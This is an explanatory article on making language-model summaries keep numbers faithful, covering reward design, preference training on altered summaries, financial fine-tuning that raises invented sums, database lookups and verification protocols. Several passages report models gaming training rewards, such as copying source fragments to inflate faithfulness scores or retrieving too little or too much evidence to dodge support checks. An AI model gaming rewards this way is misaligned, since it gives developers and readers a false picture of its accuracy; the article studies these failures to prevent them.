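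An earlier version of Si and colleagues' training, which rewarded only the short answer, failed more visibly. The model learned to copy fragments of the source even when asked for a summary, and its score for writing quality fell from 64.3 before any training to 23.5. The faithfulness score also became meaningless, because the source always supports a fragment copied from it.

If a source has twelve important figures, one summary might state only two, both correctly, while another states all twelve with one mistake. A reward based only on the share of stated figures that are correct gives the first summary 1.00 and the second 0.92. F1, which also accounts for omitted figures, gives them 0.29 and 0.92.

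Several recent methods therefore reward completeness as well. *ASCRIBE* (2026), which trains small models to write clinical notes in Thai, uses one reward for covering the consultation and another for statements the transcript supports. *KuaFu* (2026) has the clearest result, although its sources are long records of user behaviour instead of documents. Its reward scored completeness and penalized fabrication, omission, events placed at the wrong time and broken reasoning. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% on 1,000 test questions, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%. Missed or incomplete answers became only slightly more common.

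Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, approach the same problem from the other side. Their model keeps a running summary $z$ of a long text, and a second model estimates how much the summary helps with later questions whose answers are $Y$:

$$\text{usefulness} = \log\frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y)}$$

If the second model gives the right answer a probability of 5% without the summary and 80% with it, the reward is $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$. A summary that left out a figure needed to answer a question would get a lower reward. But Jeong and colleagues argue that rewarding usefulness alone encourages the model to make up text that fits the answers, so they add a reward for summaries that stay tied to the previous summary and the newly read text.

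Rewarding only correct final answers can make a model less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), this training improved the answers of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps improved both. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) warns that an agent that searches for its own sources could avoid having to support its claims by retrieving too little, or could retrieve so much that something is bound to support them.

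### Learning from altered summaries

Preference training shows a model two summaries of the same source, one faithful and one with errors. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model $\pi$ to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the source, $y_w$ the faithful summary, $y_l$ the altered one and $\pi_0$ the original model. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the original. If the two summaries are identical up to one number, everything before that number cancels out, so the training concentrates on what differs.

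In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) made such pairs automatically. Software found the named entities in a good summary, and a language model replaced them with false values. Named entities usually include dates, percentages and sums of money. The model then reworded one or more sentences and added unsupported details. The table shows the faithfulness scores of Qwen2.5 models.

| Parameters | Original model | Fine-tuned on good summaries | Trained on pairs |
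|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The pairs helped the smallest models, but at 3 billion parameters and above they did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. False values alone didn't help. The smallest model scored 0.71 with pairs that had only altered entities, and reached 0.77 only when the bad summaries also contained a little unsupported text. This weakens the case for fixing number errors by training on altered numbers, although a language model generated the false values here. Values taken from elsewhere in the source, as in HERMAN's training, would be closer to the mistakes that research agents make.

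Another option is to train on a model's real mistakes. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) has a model revise its own draft after a detector marks likely errors, then uses the draft and the revision as a preference pair for training. The detector's accuracy therefore limits how well the training can work.

### Training that makes numbers worse

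Training a model on financial text can make it handle financial figures worse. Li and Liu (2026) found this with Mistral-7B, an old and small model, in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. They had it summarize 240 financial texts and counted the summaries with invented sums of money.

| Training | Summaries with invented sums |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.4% |
| 1,000 examples of financial writing | 82.5% |
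| 3,500 examples of financial writing | 64.6% |
| 3,500 examples of financial writing, financial questions and calculations | 90.8% |

The abstract gives 98% for the last version, but the table and the text both give 90.8%. The trained models had memorized stock phrases. An operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million" appeared in summaries of unrelated texts, and the most frequent such phrases appeared in more than a third of the outputs. When the source contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented an amount in 0.8% of summaries, and the trained models did so in at least 90%.

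Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations makes the problem worse. Their comparison can't quite show this, because they added the financial questions and the calculations together. The 64.6% also overstates how well that model did, since it sometimes got stuck repeating one sentence. But these flaws are unlikely to account for the basic result, which fits the evidence that models distort figures for reasons other than poor arithmetic. The training examples showed the model that financial summaries are full of numbers but gave no indication of when to leave a number out.

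### Taking the figure out of the model's hands

Software can look up a published figure, so a model doesn't need to copy it. StatGPT, a system from the statistics department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), does this. When a user asks for Japan's economic growth in 2024, for example, the language model turns the question into a structured query that names the dataset, country, indicator and year. The query goes to an official statistical agency's database, and the user gets the published value.

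The case for this design rests partly on a test that Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues report in *StatGPT* (2026). According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, they asked ChatGPT for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*.

| How they entered the request | Number of requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
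| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

The blog's account doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or explain what counted as correct. The percentages can't refer to whole tables, because 34% of ten tables is not a whole number. They could refer to individual figures, since each table should have 56, or to rows for single countries, which would fit if 24 of 70, 12 of 70 and 5 of 35 were correct. If one wrong year made a whole row wrong, the share of correct figures could be much higher than 14%.

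Only the five requests with the report loaded tested whether ChatGPT could restate a source it had been given. Requests in one conversation aren't independent, because a model can repeat its earlier table, so the differences between the three percentages may mean little. A score as low as 14% with the right report loaded could reflect trouble reading the file, or strict scoring, as much as trouble copying figures. The IMF also has an interest in the result, since it publishes the report and is developing the alternative. In its summary of the paper, the IMF promises exact published figures "every time" but gives no comparable score for StatGPT.

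That promise covers only the value, and the model can still choose the wrong query. In Tebrake's (2025) slides, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, a request for G7 growth and inflation figures leads to 20 possible sources and several possible indicators, including gross domestic product and gross domestic income. A model that queries the wrong one will copy a number exactly but misattribute it. The approach also works only for figures already in a database. For a trial report in a PDF, a person or program has to extract the table first.

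### Pointing to a table cell

Symbolic references apply the same idea to running text. The model writes a pointer where the number should go, and software then replaces the pointer with the number from the table. For the invented blood-pressure trial, the model might write "[drug A, share with a fall of at least 10 mmHg] of the adults given drug A", and the reader would see "38.3% of the adults given drug A". The model can't misplace a digit, and a reader can follow the pointer back to the table cell.

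*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes SymGen, a 2024 method that mixes text with references to the underlying data. Solatorio accepts that the references make checking easier but objects that they don't guarantee faithful numbers. A model could still type a number directly instead of using a reference.

Solatorio's own protocol lets the model write numbers but controls how they appear on screen. The model attaches a code to each number, linking it to a record with the indicator, country, year, unit and official value. Software compares the number with the record and displays a mark only if they match. A number without a code gets no mark, even if it is right. Each data provider can set its own matching rules, such as requiring an exact match for a drug dose or accepting an approximate figure if the text includes "about".

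This guarantees that every marked number matches some record under the chosen rule, so the rule matters a great deal. For rounding to $d$ decimal places, the paper gives

$$\text{round}_d(\hat v) = \text{round}_d(v^*)$$

where $\hat v$ is the number in the text and $v^*$ the official value. In the paper's example, growth in the Philippines was 5.7%, and a model can write 6% if the rule allows whole numbers. But the formula rounds both sides, so 6.4% would also pass. Requiring $\hat v = \text{round}_d(v^*)$ would fix this.

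The paper proves properties of the protocol but doesn't measure how much it reduces errors in practice. The reduction would depend on how reliably models attach the codes. Readers may also start to ignore the marks if too many correct numbers lack them.

### The right figure in the wrong sentence

None of these designs checks whether the sentence describes the number correctly. In Solatorio's protocol, the record for the Philippines includes the country and the year, but the software compares only the value. "Inflation in Indonesia was 5.7%" would get a verification mark if the model attached the code for Philippine growth. Likewise, a pointer to the median forecast in the AI Impacts survey would insert the correct value, 5%, into "[median] of respondents expect extinction", even though 5% is the median probability respondents gave, not a share of respondents.

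People can miss such errors too. One article in the HERMAN study reported that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. One draft had premiums rising "by 9%" and the other "by 9.5%". HERMAN chose the second, and all three volunteers agreed it was more faithful. Both drafts are wrong, because 9.5% was the new tax rate, not the increase. The rate would rise by 3.5 percentage points, and premiums would rise by much less than 9.5%.

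The software could partly fix this by inserting a whole phrase, such as "a median answer of 5%" or "38.3% of the 240 adults given drug A", instead of a bare number. The statistic and the denominator would then come from the table along with the value. The prose would be stiffer, and the model could still write something misleading around the phrase or leave out the comparison with the placebo.

### A procedure for writers and developers

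1. Give the model the full source and tell it to match each claim to its evidence. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, doing both more than halved the share of overstated conclusions.
2. List what has to survive, such as the comparison group, the sample size, the interval and the degree of certainty. Specific instructions of this kind helped with company filings and scientific findings, while a general request to avoid inaccuracies made most models broaden their conclusions more often.
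3. If the figures are in a table or database, have software insert them, preferably with their labels. This rules out copying errors by design, but someone still has to check that the model chose the right cell.
4. Check the remaining numbers together with the words around them, using both a rule-based checker and an LLM judge. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' test, the numbers that both accepted were almost always right. A person should look up the others in the source before deleting any, because many of them will be correct.
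5. Read the summary without the source and write down what it leads you to believe, then compare that with the source. Entailment checks can't detect misleading omissions, which seem to explain some of the changed conclusions in Lee and colleagues' study.
6. Before and after training a model, count both the figures it gets wrong and the important figures it leaves out. Li and Liu's models show how badly training can affect the first count, and a model can improve it simply by writing fewer numbers.
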